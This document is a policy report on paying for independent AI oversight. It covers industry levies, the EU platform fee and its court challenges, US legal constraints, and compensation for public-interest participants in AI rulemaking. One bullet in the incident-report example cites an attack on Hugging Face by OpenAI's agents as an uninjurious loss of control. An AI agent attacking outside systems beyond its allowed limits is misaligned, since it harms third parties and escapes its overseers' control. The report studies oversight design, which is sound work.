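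But federal law requires most firms that sell securities to the public to join FINRA, so a firm that resents the fees or inspections can't leave and stay in business. The SEC must approve most of FINRA's rules and hears appeals against its penalties. A standards body founded by three AI companies would start with neither mandatory membership nor a government supervisor. Its members could resign, other developers could ignore it, and nobody outside could reject a weak standard. Congress could add both features by law, and the result would then resemble a compulsory levy with industry representatives on the board.

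FINRA's record is mixed. After Allen Stanford's multi-billion-dollar fraud collapsed in 2009, a review commissioned by FINRA found that the organisation and its predecessor had received credible warnings years earlier and failed to pursue them properly, partly because staff were unsure whether they had authority over the certificates of deposit Stanford sold. The SEC, a government agency, did no better. Its inspector general reported in 2010 that SEC staff had suspected a fraud since 1997. The case therefore doesn't show that industry funding caused FINRA's failure.

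An AI body might face the same uncertainty about its powers if a danger arose in an area its standards did not cover, such as a company's internal use of unreleased models. New York's law and the FRONTIER Act both expressly cover such use. A body whose standards came from the developers would have to persuade its members to include it, though they might prefer to keep that work private.

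## Can a levy on a handful of developers leave its recipients independent?

A compulsory levy would stop a developer from punishing an evaluator or watchdog by withholding funding. But the developer would still control access to its models, and the government would gain influence over the recipients. Both problems are harder in frontier AI than in auditing or electricity. A levy on frontier developers might have five or ten payers, whose revenues can change greatly within a year, while thousands of listed companies pay for the PCAOB. An evaluator also needs the developer's unreleased models, and often its staff and records, whereas a residents' group can oppose a utility without entering its power stations.

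### When the largest payer leaves

Suppose five developers pay for a fund that spends $100 million a year. The table shows what the other four would pay if the largest stopped contributing.

| Developer | Pays now | After A leaves a voluntary pool | After A leaves a levy with a fixed total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $45 million | Nothing | Nothing |
| B | $30 million | $30 million | $54.5 million |
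| C | $15 million | $15 million | $27.3 million |
| D | $6 million | $6 million | $10.9 million |
| E | $4 million | $4 million | $7.3 million |
| Total | $100 million | $55 million | $100 million |

The voluntary pool loses $45 million and has to drop almost half its work. The levy still raises $100 million because the other four make up the difference:

new bill = old bill × 100 ÷ (100 − 45) ≈ old bill × 1.82

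Their bills each rise by about 82%. A levy at a fixed rate, such as 1% of revenue, would lose the $45 million just as the pool does, even though payment is compulsory.

A company could escape a compulsory levy by winning a court case, falling below the law's threshold or withdrawing from the state that imposed it. Its rivals would have good reason to report any cheating. But they would also want a smaller fund, and by Olson's reasoning five companies can organise far more easily than millions of customers. If they persuaded the legislature to cut the fund by 10%, A would save $4.5 million a year, which would pay for a lot of lobbying. The listed company with a $140,200 PCAOB bill would save only about $14,000 from a similar cut.

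The legislature could reduce the fund's dependence on A by capping each developer's share. With a cap of 25%, A, B and C would pay $25 million each, D $15 million and E $10 million. No developer would then dominate the fund, but E would pay two and a half times as much as before.

### Which base is hardest to avoid?

| Base | Stability | How a developer could avoid it | Ease of audit |
|---|---|---|---|
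| Revenue | Shares shift as products succeed or fail | Attribute AI income to other products | Easy for a whole group, hard for AI alone |
| AI spending | Rises before a model goes on sale, but unevenly | Record AI costs as general research or cloud costs | Moderate, with a clear definition |
| Training compute | Very uneven, because large training runs are occasional | Split a run, or move work into stages that don't count | Hard without records from data centres |
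| Flat fee | Steady while the number of payers stays the same | Stay below the threshold | Very easy |

When the levy is based on revenue, one company's growth changes every company's bill. If D's revenue tripled while the others' stayed the same, D's bill would rise from $6 million to $16.1 million, and A's would fall from $45 million to $40.2 million.

A levy runs into more trouble when the revenue it applies to shrinks. The US Universal Service Fund subsidises telephone and internet service for groups such as rural households and schools. Telecommunications companies pay it a percentage of their revenue from interstate and international calls, and as customers moved to services exempt from the charge, the percentage rose from under 6% in 2000 to more than 36% in 2025. The rate of an AI levy could rise in the same way if developers came to earn their money from products the law didn't cover.

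Training compute is the number of operations a company uses to train its models. New York's Act already uses it to decide which models count as frontier models, so the state will need the figures anyway. But companies often keep these figures secret, and a developer might complete one very large training run this year and none next year. Better training methods can also make a model more capable without more compute, so a levy based on compute could become less closely tied to the danger it was meant to reflect.

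A flat fee would cost each of the five developers $20 million. If one left, each of the others would pay $25 million, a rise of only 25%. However, E would pay five times as much as under the original shares, which might discourage smaller companies from building frontier models.

AI spending averaged over three years, the period the FRONTIER Act uses, looks like the best compromise despite the accounting problems, because averaging would smooth out spikes in spending from large training runs.

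### Europe's fee on large platforms

The European Union already charges a small group of technology companies for their own supervision. Its Digital Services Act (DSA) places extra duties on platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, such as assessing the risk that they spread illegal content. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2023/1127* (2023) divides the cost of supervising them:

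basic fee = next year's estimated cost × (U × T) ÷ (sum of U × T for all services)

U reflects a service's monthly users, and T is the fraction of the year that the extra duties applied to it. The companies pay for each year by the end of the previous December, so none can threaten to cut off work already under way.

No company pays more than 0.05% of its group's worldwide profit in the previous year. A company that made a loss pays nothing, and the others cover its share until they reach their own limits. SiliconANGLE (2024) reported first-year fees of about €11 million for Meta and €3.9 million for TikTok. X, Amazon and Snapchat paid almost nothing, according to Techzine's *X and Amazon pay approximately no supervisory fee for European DSA*. Despite its size, Amazon had reported a loss for 2022. In a statement reproduced by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, Meta complained that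 loss-making companies pay nothing even if they have many users or take up more of the regulator's time.

A profit cap would work badly for AI developers that spend more than they earn. If A and B in the earlier example made losses, C would owe $60 million, D $24 million and E $16 million. To pay $60 million under the cap, C would need a yearly profit of $120 billion. Raising the whole $100 million would take combined profits of at least $200 billion, however the companies divided that sum.

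Meta and TikTok challenged their fees as disproportionate and based on a flawed method, according to Reuters' *Meta and TikTok challenge tech fees in second highest EU court* (2025). The Commission had relied on estimates from two data firms because companies counted their users in different ways and some claimed confidentiality. The EU's General Court annulled both companies' 2023 fees in September 2025, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release *Digital Services Act* (2025).

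The companies won on a narrow point. In *TikTok Technology v Commission* (2025), the General Court of the European Union accepted that the Commission could use one method for everyone, since the fee depends on each service's size relative to the others. But it held that counting users was an essential part of setting the fee, so the Commission should have put the method in a delegated act, a type of regulation that the European Parliament or national governments can block, rather than in an annex to each company's bill. Tar and Newman (2025), in *Meta, TikTok win on DSA fees; EU judges leave methodology dispute unresolved*, point out that this left the companies' main complaints undecided. The court also did not rule on the profit cap.

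The judges kept the annulled fees in force for up to 12 months after the ruling becomes final, because an immediate refund could have left the Commission without money for supervision. MLex's *Meta and TikTok supervisory fee wins appealed by EU Commission* (2026) reports that the Commission then appealed. By the end of March 2026, eleven cases about the fee were pending, including challenges by Google, Amazon and the online retailer Zalando. Yet every company had paid its 2025 bill on time, according to the European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2026). Those bills totaled €54.8 million.

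New York could face a similar lawsuit over its undefined "pro rata shares". The legislature could reduce the risk by specifying in the law how each company's share is calculated and requiring companies to pay while a case continues.

The fee has not stopped the Commission from acting against the companies that pay it. By the end of 2025 it had opened 19 formal proceedings under the DSA, and that December it fined X €120 million, the first fine under the law. This is only modest reassurance for evaluators, because the Commission is a large public institution with other funding and its own legal powers. The fee also leaves the Commission little room to save for a crisis. It spent €15.7 million less than it had forecast for 2025, partly because it hired staff late, and must deduct this surplus from a later year's estimate.

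The fee now covers an AI developer. On 31 August 2026, the Commission designated OpenAI's ChatGPT as a very large search engine, making it the first AI chatbot with such a designation (Hajdari, 2026, *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules*). The law firm Slaughter and May says ChatGPT must comply by January 2027. OpenAI's first substantial bill should therefore come in late 2027, although it would owe nothing if its group made a loss in 2026. The money will pay for supervision under the DSA, not for tests of whether a model could help someone build a weapon.

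### Could US law support a levy?

US courts distinguish between a fee, which covers the cost of serving or regulating the payer, and a tax, which raises money for the public. In 1974 the Supreme Court ruled that, under a general law on fees, the Federal Communications Commission could charge cable companies for the value they received but not for benefits to the public. An AI regulator would therefore need a statute that clearly lets it recover the cost of protecting the public.

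Congress can impose a levy on a handful of developers. In *Skinner v. Mid-America Pipeline* (1989), the Supreme Court unanimously upheld a charge on pipeline companies that funded safety regulation. Congress had capped the total at 105% of the programme's appropriation and let the Transportation Department divide it among the companies by mileage, volume or revenue. The Court said the same constitutional test applied whether the charge was a fee or a tax.

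State constitutions can be stricter. California's treats many charges as taxes that need a two-thirds vote in each house of the legislature, but it exempts charges that cover the reasonable cost of inspections and audits. A levy that pays for state inspectors would fit that exemption more easily than a levy that funds grants to watchdogs.

The Constitution also limits how far Congress can delegate decisions about money. In *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), the Supreme Court upheld the Universal Service Fund by six votes to three, although Congress had set neither a rate nor a cap. The majority thought it was enough that the law described what the fund was for and required the FCC to collect a "sufficient" amount, which ruled out collecting more than the programmes needed. A private non-profit estimates the fund's needs, but the FCC decides. By the same reasoning, an AI clearinghouse could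 propose its own budget if a government agency had real power to reject it. The FRONTIER Act similarly requires its registration fee to be "sufficient to offset the expenses" of the register.

### Can the law make developers fund their critics?

The best-known case on this question involved TURN, which the CPUC allowed in 1983 to put its own material in Pacific Gas & Electric's billing envelopes four times a year. The company objected to carrying its opponent's views, and in 1986 the Supreme Court agreed by five votes to three. But the lead opinion said the state could support fair regulation in ways that didn't violate the company's rights, "such as awarding costs and fees". This is encouraging for intervenor compensation, though the Court was not deciding whether such awards were lawful.

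Later cases concern money more directly. In 2001 the Court struck down a compulsory charge on mushroom companies that paid mostly for advertising. In 2005 it upheld a similar charge on beef producers because the government controlled the advertisements, which made them government speech. A levy that pays for state inspectors should therefore be safe. Using a levy to pay independent evaluators is probably defensible as part of a wider system of regulation, but a watchdog that used the money to campaign against developers would invite a legal challenge.

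Government control makes the charge easier to defend in court but the watchdog less independent. A 2000 case about compulsory student fees at the University of Wisconsin offers one way out. The Court allowed the university to fund student groups whose views some students disliked, as long as it ignored those views when distributing the money. A fund could likewise choose watchdogs by their competence and record, whether they wanted stricter or looser rules, though courts might not extend a ruling about universities to companies. Congress could also pay watchdogs from general taxation, but they would then depend on its yearly spending decisions, as the FTC's participants did.

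### Antitrust risk in a voluntary pool

Developers that form a voluntary pool are competitors making an agreement, so antitrust law applies. Sharing the cost of tests is fairly low-risk if the pool is open to every developer and its administrator keeps each developer's plans secret from the others. Agreeing on release dates, or refusing to do business with developers that fail the pool's tests, would be much riskier. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected engineers' argument that safety justified a ban on competitive bidding. A pool that fixed evaluators' pay could also face a complaint that the developers were using their combined buying power to hold down fees.

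Rivals can also misuse safety standards. Steel companies once recruited 230 people to attend a standards meeting and vote against plastic pipes for electrical wiring, and in *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988) the Supreme Court upheld the resulting antitrust verdict. Large AI developers could favour tests that only they can afford. An independent administrator would reduce this danger. With a compulsory levy, companies would not need to agree with each other to pay, but they could still collude over the standards.

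### Who could dismiss the people who run the fund?

On 29 June 2026, the Supreme Court held 6–3 in *Trump v. Slaughter* that Congress may not restrict the president's power to remove FTC commissioners. Gibson Dunn's *Supreme Court Rules “Independent” Executive Agencies Unconstitutional* (2026) explains that the decision overruled a 1935 precedent. Sidley's *The End of the Independent Agency* says the principle covers the heads of agencies that exercise executive power. DLA Piper's *Supreme Court overrules Humphrey’s Executor, upholds Federal Reserve independence* (2026) reports that the Court protected the Federal Reserve's independence the same day. A new AI regulator could not count on the same treatment.

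Texas Standard notes that the ruling puts in doubt the independence of the Consumer Product Safety Commission, one of the agencies that once paid participants. The ruling also further weakens the PCAOB's position, because the president can now presumably dismiss the SEC commissioners, who can dismiss the board. State regulators differ because a governor's power over them depends on state law.

Secure funding does little to protect an agency's independence if the president can replace the people who spend it. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau draws its money from the Federal Reserve without a yearly vote in Congress, and the Supreme Court upheld that arrangement in 2024. The following February, President Trump's acting director told the Federal Reserve that the bureau needed no money for the next quarter. Later that year, Congress nearly halved the maximum the bureau could draw.

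A private body that gave grants but could not fine or order anyone might escape the ruling, because the argument that it exercises executive power would be weaker. No court has settled this for an AI fund. Garcia and Siegel Singh, in their Federation of American Scientists memo, also cite *Loper Bright* (2024), in which the Supreme Court told judges to stop deferring to agencies' interpretations of unclear laws. That is another reason for Congress to write the levy's formula into the statute.

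### What each safeguard removes

If payment is compulsory, a developer can't defund a recipient by withdrawing, but it can still lobby for a smaller fund or delay the levy formula with lawsuits. A reserve equal to the largest annual payment by any one developer, $45 million in the earlier example, would keep evaluators working if a judge ordered that payment returned.

A multi-year budget gives opponents fewer chances to cut the fund. The SEC can press the PCAOB every year, whereas a five-year budget would normally come up for debate only once in that time. Evaluators might still become cautious as renewal approached. If a fifth of the grants expired each year, no single round of decisions could threaten all recipients, but the legislature could still repeal the levy.

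Neutral assignment stops a developer from choosing a lenient evaluator, the way Gujarat's factories used to choose their auditors, but it leaves evaluators dependent on whoever assigns the work. A random draw would help, but if there are five qualified evaluators and two have a conflict of interest, only three remain in the draw. Watchdogs need a different rule, because groups that speak for the public must be able to choose their own cases.

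If a separate board distributes the money, a regulator can't punish its critics by refusing their claims, as the CPUC could in theory punish TURN, but the board still depends on whoever appoints it. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* (July 2026) warns of "composition drift", in which shifting conflicts of interest among a board's public members turn it away from public priorities. The article argues that only non-industry money should pay for defining what "safe" means, while developers should pay for shared testing tools. That would keep developers' money out of the most sensitive decisions, but the people who wrote the standards would then depend on donors or Congress.

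Publication rights prevent a developer from blocking an unfavourable report, but the developer can still demand redactions or refuse the evaluator future access. The government could also suppress a finding, since a report on a model's ability to help with cyberattacks may be useful to attackers. A fund could require evaluators to publish at least their overall conclusion and the reason for any missing details.

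Even well-funded evaluators would depend on developers for access unless the law guaranteed it. With that guarantee, an evaluator could publish a harsh report without risking its next assessment. A hostile developer could still answer slowly or discourage its employees from speaking, so evaluators would also need deadlines for responses and protection for their sources. The law should also settle who pays for computing. If evaluators spent $30 million of a $100 million fund on using the developers' models at full price, 30% of the levy would go back to the companies that paid it.

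Limits on staff movement reduce the temptation to please a future employer. Compulsory funding failed to do this in the KPMG case. These limits are costly in AI because evaluators and developers compete for the same people. A fund could keep paying researchers' salaries during a one-year ban on joining a developer they had examined. If it supported 50 researchers earning $400,000 each and five left for such developers every year, the annual cost would be $2 million, or 2% of the $100 million fund. Evaluators could still hire developers' former staff, but the fund could bar those hires from assessing their old employer for a few years.

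## Where in AI governance could paid public-interest participants act?

Funding public-interest participants is of little use unless there are proceedings they can take part in. California's test for awarding compensation requires a case with parties, evidence and a reasoned decision, and frontier AI governance has few such cases. Rulemaking comes closest, since an agency must usually publish a draft rule, accept comments from anyone and explain its final decision.

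None of the AI forums in the table has a scheme for paying public-interest participants. Utility commissions in some states have such schemes, and they now hear cases about electricity for AI data centres.

| Forum | Who may take part | What outsiders may see | Must the decision answer them? | Payment for watchdogs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York's rules under the RAISE Act | Anyone, by written comment | The proposed rule, but not incident reports | Yes | None |
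| California's designation of IVOs under SB 813 | Bodies the agency consults or puts on a working group | The published criteria | Not under SB 813 itself | None |
| Rules under the FRONTIER Act bill | Anyone, by written comment | The proposed rule | Yes, if the comment is significant | None |
| Licences and emergency orders under the same bill | The applicant or developer, and expert panels on licences | Final orders, with redactions | No | None |
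| Illinois's audits under SB 315 | The developer and its auditor | Whatever the developer or state publishes | No | None |
| The EU's code of practice | Developers, with civil society in support | Drafts of the code | No | None |
| The White House accord | The companies and the evaluators they engage | Not settled | No | None |
| Utility cases about data centres | Intervenors the commission admits | The utility's evidence, sometimes under a confidentiality agreement | Yes | Available in some states |

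### New York's rules

Davis Wright Tremaine notes that New York's office may adopt regulations "as needed". According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, the regulations could require developers to report or publish more, including what happened after a critical safety incident. The state's general rulemaking law lets anyone comment on a proposed regulation. The agency must then publish an assessment of the comments and explain why it rejected any significant alternatives. That assessment would help a reviewer judge whether a watchdog had changed the rule.

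The office can also issue guidance, which normally needs no comment period. According to National Law Review, the department's guidance already gives developers 30 days after each quarter to file their summaries of internal risks. The office could also use guidance for more important matters, such as how much detail a summary should contain.

Watchdogs have even less opportunity to act in enforcement. The attorney general brings the cases, and the Act creates no private right of action, so a watchdog can't sue a developer under it and ask for legal fees. A member of the public may report an incident to the office, but doing so doesn't make them a party to any proceeding.

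Larger questions may go to the legislature. Spangler (2026), in *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*, reports the governor's remark that the state could also require safeguards such as a "kill switch". The office's current powers mainly concern transparency, so such a rule would probably need a new law. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of AI laws by the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that an early version of the RAISE Act required outside evaluation, but fierce opposition led legislators to remove the requirement. California's legislators added a similar requirement to SB 53 in July 2025 and then removed it. Intervenor compensation would not have paid anyone to defend these provisions, because it covers work before a regulator, not lobbying legislators.

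### California's working groups

California's Government Operations Agency has until 1 January 2028 to develop criteria for designating independent verification organisations (IVOs) and procedures for suspending them. Under the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), it must convene working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. Consumer, labour and civil society organisations have no guaranteed place in these groups and appear only on a list of bodies for the agency to consult "as appropriate".

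The agency must report the groups' findings to the legislature, but SB 813 does not require it to reply to individual participants. California's general rulemaking law would require replies if the criteria count as regulations, but SB 813 does not specify whether they do.

Developers don't have to hire a designated IVO, but the criteria could still matter in court. When someone claims that an AI system caused harm, an audit that followed a recognised standard is relevant but not conclusive evidence. A weak standard could make it easier for a developer to defend itself.

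After-the-fact awards would work poorly for a working group because members may spend months reaching a common position, and nobody could then say whose argument produced it. A grant or a fixed payment per meeting would be simpler. The Consumer Federation of America has asked Maryland's legislators to reserve two places on a proposed AI working group for consumer-protection non-profits. Even with a reserved place, a small organisation would have to spare someone who can follow the technical discussion.

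### The FRONTIER Act's open rules and closed cases

The bill before the U.S. House of Representatives would require the Department of Commerce to follow the ordinary federal rulemaking procedure for every regulation. The department would have to consider public comments, and courts expect agencies to answer the significant ones. It would have 180 days to set minimum requirements for safety frameworks and write the licensing rules for IVOs. At least every two years, it would review the thresholds that decide which developers the law covers. It could raise those thresholds but not lower them, so a watchdog taking part in a review could at most prevent developers from being exempted.

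Decisions about particular organisations and models would be much less open. An applicant for an IVO licence would submit its methods to the department, and expert panels could advise on whether to grant or revoke the licence. The bill gives outsiders no express right to read or oppose the application.

The nearest equivalent to a rate case would be a hearing on a provisional order suspending a dangerous model. The developer could request the hearing, see all the information behind the order and require the government to justify the order with evidence. The department would have to decide within 30 days of the request. A watchdog that thought the model was still dangerous would have no right to appear at this hearing or when the developer later asked the department to lift the order.

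Outsiders would have little access to the IVOs' reports either. Developers would publish redacted versions. Only federal officials and participating state attorneys general could ask for a review of the redactions, so a watchdog would have to persuade one of them to do so. Reports held by the government would be exempt from freedom-of-information requests.

The bill doesn't authorize the department to pay participants, and federal court rulings suggest that the department would need that authority from Congress. The bill would also stop states from imposing new substantive obligations on developers concerning risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reports. New York's office could then lose much of what it regulates, and Illinois could lose its audits. SB 813 might survive, because it doesn't oblige developers to do anything.

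### Illinois, Europe and the White House

Illinois's compulsory AI audits have no parties, so a watchdog can't submit evidence or question the auditor. If a state agency wrote rules on what the audits must cover, a watchdog could take part in that rulemaking. Illinois already compensates intervenors in utility cases and could use that experience to design a scheme for AI oversight.

The European AI Office drew up its code of practice in 2024 and 2025 with independent chairs and nearly 1,000 participants from companies, universities and civil society. Participants commented on successive drafts, but the chairs did not have to answer each comment, and developers could choose whether to sign the final code. The AI Act gives businesses that build on a general-purpose model an express right to complain to the AI Office about its developer, but it gives watchdogs no equivalent right.

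The EU gives grants to public-interest groups that represent consumers, workers and the environment in Europe's standards bodies, which are writing technical standards for high-risk AI systems. This is probably the closest existing arrangement to paid participation in AI governance. However, the standards cover uses such as recruitment software rather than frontier models, and the money comes from the EU's budget rather than a levy.

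The White House accord is voluntary and doesn't lead to a regulator's decision, so a watchdog would have no proceeding to join.

### Electricity for data centres

Paid intervenors already work on one consequence of the AI boom. In November 2024 Pacific Gas & Electric asked the CPUC for standard rules on connecting very large customers, including data centres, directly to its high-voltage network. TURN took part in the case and can claim its costs through the usual intervenor compensation process.

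Cases like this are about who bears the financial risk of new equipment. Suppose a utility builds a $100 million substation for a data centre, and the data centre company agrees to repay $10 million a year for ten years. If the data centre closes after four years, $60 million remains unpaid, excluding interest. Other customers may have to cover it unless the contract guarantees a minimum payment or the data centre company provides security. An intervenor can argue for such terms and challenge the utility's demand forecast.

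A utility commission has no authority to rule on whether an AI model could help someone build a weapon. If a watchdog raised the question, the commission would probably exclude its evidence and not pay for its hours. These cases therefore show how AI watchdogs could be compensated, but they don't give watchdogs a way to work on model safety.

Even utility regulators can decide a matter without a contested hearing. Michigan's commission did this in December 2025, when it approved DTE Electric's contracts to supply a 1.4-gigawatt data centre intended for OpenAI and Oracle. The attorney general objected, and the utility had redacted parts of the contracts. Michigan has a fund for intervenors, but a grant can't pay for cross-examining witnesses if the commission holds no hearing.

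### What would an award for an AI rule look like?

Proposals to pay public-interest participants for work on AI rules are hard to find. Most proposals for funding AI oversight concern auditors and evaluators. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a blueprint for federal AI law from the advocacy group ARI, would have the regulator periodically review its minimum safety standards and draw on independent research. These reviews would give public-interest participants a regular opportunity to contribute.

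California offers a precedent for compensation outside utilities and insurance. State law has allowed its health plan regulator to pay consumer groups that contribute substantially to a regulation. The money, up to $350,000 a year, comes from assessments on the plans. New York could adapt the idea for its AI office.

Suppose the office proposes a standard form for the report that developers must file within 72 hours of an incident. A watchdog makes three recommendations:

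- **A follow-up report after 30 days.** Developers may amend their first report when they learn more, but the Act doesn't require it.
- **Reports of lost control even when nobody is hurt.** New York's definition covers a loss of control only if it causes death or bodily injury. The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents is not known to have injured anyone, so a similar event might not count. The FRONTIER Act's definition has no such condition.
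- **A simple form for the public.** The Act lets members of the public report incidents, and the watchdog drafts a form for them.

We assume hourly rates of $500 for a lawyer, $400 for a technical expert and $300 for an analyst, which are within the range that the CPUC allowed TURN.

| Work | Lawyer's hours | Expert's hours | Analyst's hours | Claimed | Paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow-up report | 20 | 40 | 20 | $32,000 | $32,000 |
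| Loss of control without injury | 25 | 35 | 10 | $29,500 | $9,500 |
| Form for the public | 5 | 5 | 20 | $10,500 | Nothing |
| Preparing the claim, at half rate | 8 | 0 | 0 | $2,000 | $2,000 |
| Total | 58 | 80 | 50 | $74,000 | $43,500 |

The watchdog argued for a follow-up after 30 days, and the office decides to require one after 45. Arguing for 30 days took no more work than arguing for 45 would have, so the watchdog receives the full amount for this recommendation. The office concludes that it lacks the power to cover harmless losses of control, but it adopts the watchdog's definition of the term. The watchdog's timesheets list 23 hours of work on the definition, worth $9,500. The office's staff had already drafted an almost identical public form, so the watchdog receives nothing for its version.

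The last result would be unfair if the watchdog had no way of knowing about the staff's draft. California's notice of intent would help, because the office could warn a group about overlap before the group did the work. The test should also cover the successful defence of a draft rule. If developers asked for the 72 hours to start only after an internal investigation, and the watchdog helped persuade the office to refuse, its work would have been useful even though the draft stayed the same.

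Someone outside the AI office should decide the claim, since a watchdog will often be criticising the office's own draft. The state could also advance part of the money. A 20% advance, the limit in Massachusetts, would give this watchdog $14,800 of its estimated costs before the office made any decision.

The levy on large developers could pay for the award, but the legislature should expressly authorize this. Otherwise, a developer could argue that the cost of administering the law doesn't include public-interest participants' fees. A developer that paid 45% of the levy would contribute $19,575 to this award.

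### Commenting on secret reports

The watchdog in this example would have to argue for better incident reports without having read one. Reports to New York's office are confidential and exempt from public records requests, according to PolicyRisk. From 2028 the office will publish anonymised totals, but there are so few developers that if it recorded two incidents in a year, journalists might easily guess whose they were. The office therefore has a reason to reveal very little.

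TURN had much better access in the AT&T merger case, where it obtained thousands of pages of confidential data. New York could let a watchdog's named expert read selected reports under similar restrictions. The FRONTIER Act would let developers require auditors to read documents on the developer's premises and limit what the auditors copy or write down. The watchdog's expert could accept the same terms, along with a temporary ban on working for a rival developer.

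This would prevent the watchdog's expert from telling members or reporters what the documents contained, so a group that relies on public pressure might prefer not to see them. The office could reduce the need for access by publishing more useful statistics. For example, if 12 of the first 20 reports did not identify a cause, that figure alone would support a compulsory follow-up.

Narayan (2026), in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, suggests that states share these reports through a secure platform financial regulators already use. More officials could then check a developer's account, but watchdogs still could not read it.

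### Who could do the work?

Few organisations have both the technical knowledge to comment on frontier AI and the freedom to criticise developers. ARI writes that "no healthy IVO market exists today" and proposes that government examiners do the work at first. Watchdogs would recruit from the same small group of people. An evaluator such as METR could itself comment on a rule, but it would risk annoying the companies that voluntarily give it access.

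Industry has no such shortage. When California's privacy agency held a hearing on rules covering AI and personal data, one business or technology group after another warned of economic damage and lawsuits, according to Daily Journal's *Tech industry clashes with California privacy agency over AI data rules*.

Compensation could slowly increase the supply of experts, since a group that expects regular work can afford to train someone. In the meantime, several watchdogs could share one expert. Some questions also need less specialist knowledge. A consumer group that has never tested a model may know a lot about how companies handle complaints or how to design a form that people will complete. Start-ups and academics might also be unable to afford to comment, and they should qualify for compensation even if they want looser rules. Otherwise the programme would be open to the accusation of bias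 that the FTC faced.

### Would paid comments slow the rules down?

New York's Department of Financial Services, which houses the AI office, can take a long time to make a rule even when it pays no one to comment. The state passed a law on "buy now, pay later" loans in May 2025. According to Cooley's *NYDFS Proposes Rules to Enact Buy Now, Pay Later Statute*, the department asked for information that July, released a draft in February 2026 and formally proposed the rules on 15 July, about 14 months after the law passed. A 60-day comment period was to follow, according to PYMNTS's *New York Seeks Public Comment on Proposed BNPL Regulations*.

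Paying for comments would not extend those 60 days, and the state could decide claims for payment after the rule took effect. The extra delay would come from reading and answering longer, more technical comments. Hourly pay would also encourage groups to write more than necessary, so the office should announce a limit on payable hours with each proposal.

The evidence from insurance doesn't settle how large the delay would be. Consumer Watchdog says rate cases take nearly the same time with and without intervenors, while a business coalition's figures showed reviews taking about twice as long when an intervenor took part. Rate cases can involve hearings and settlement talks, which aren't part of a written comment period.

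Delay would do more harm under some laws than others. The loan law takes effect only after the department adopts its rules, so every month of delay leaves borrowers without its protection. The RAISE Act's main duties begin on 1 January 2027 whether or not the office has written any rules. The FRONTIER Act's 180-day deadline would allow less delay. If the department spent 60 days drafting a rule and 60 taking comments, it would have 60 left to read them and finish the rule. The department could not wait that long to act on a dangerous model, so the bill allows provisional orders. Watchdogs could instead take part when the department considers renewing a final order, which it would have to do every 90 days to keep a suspension in force.
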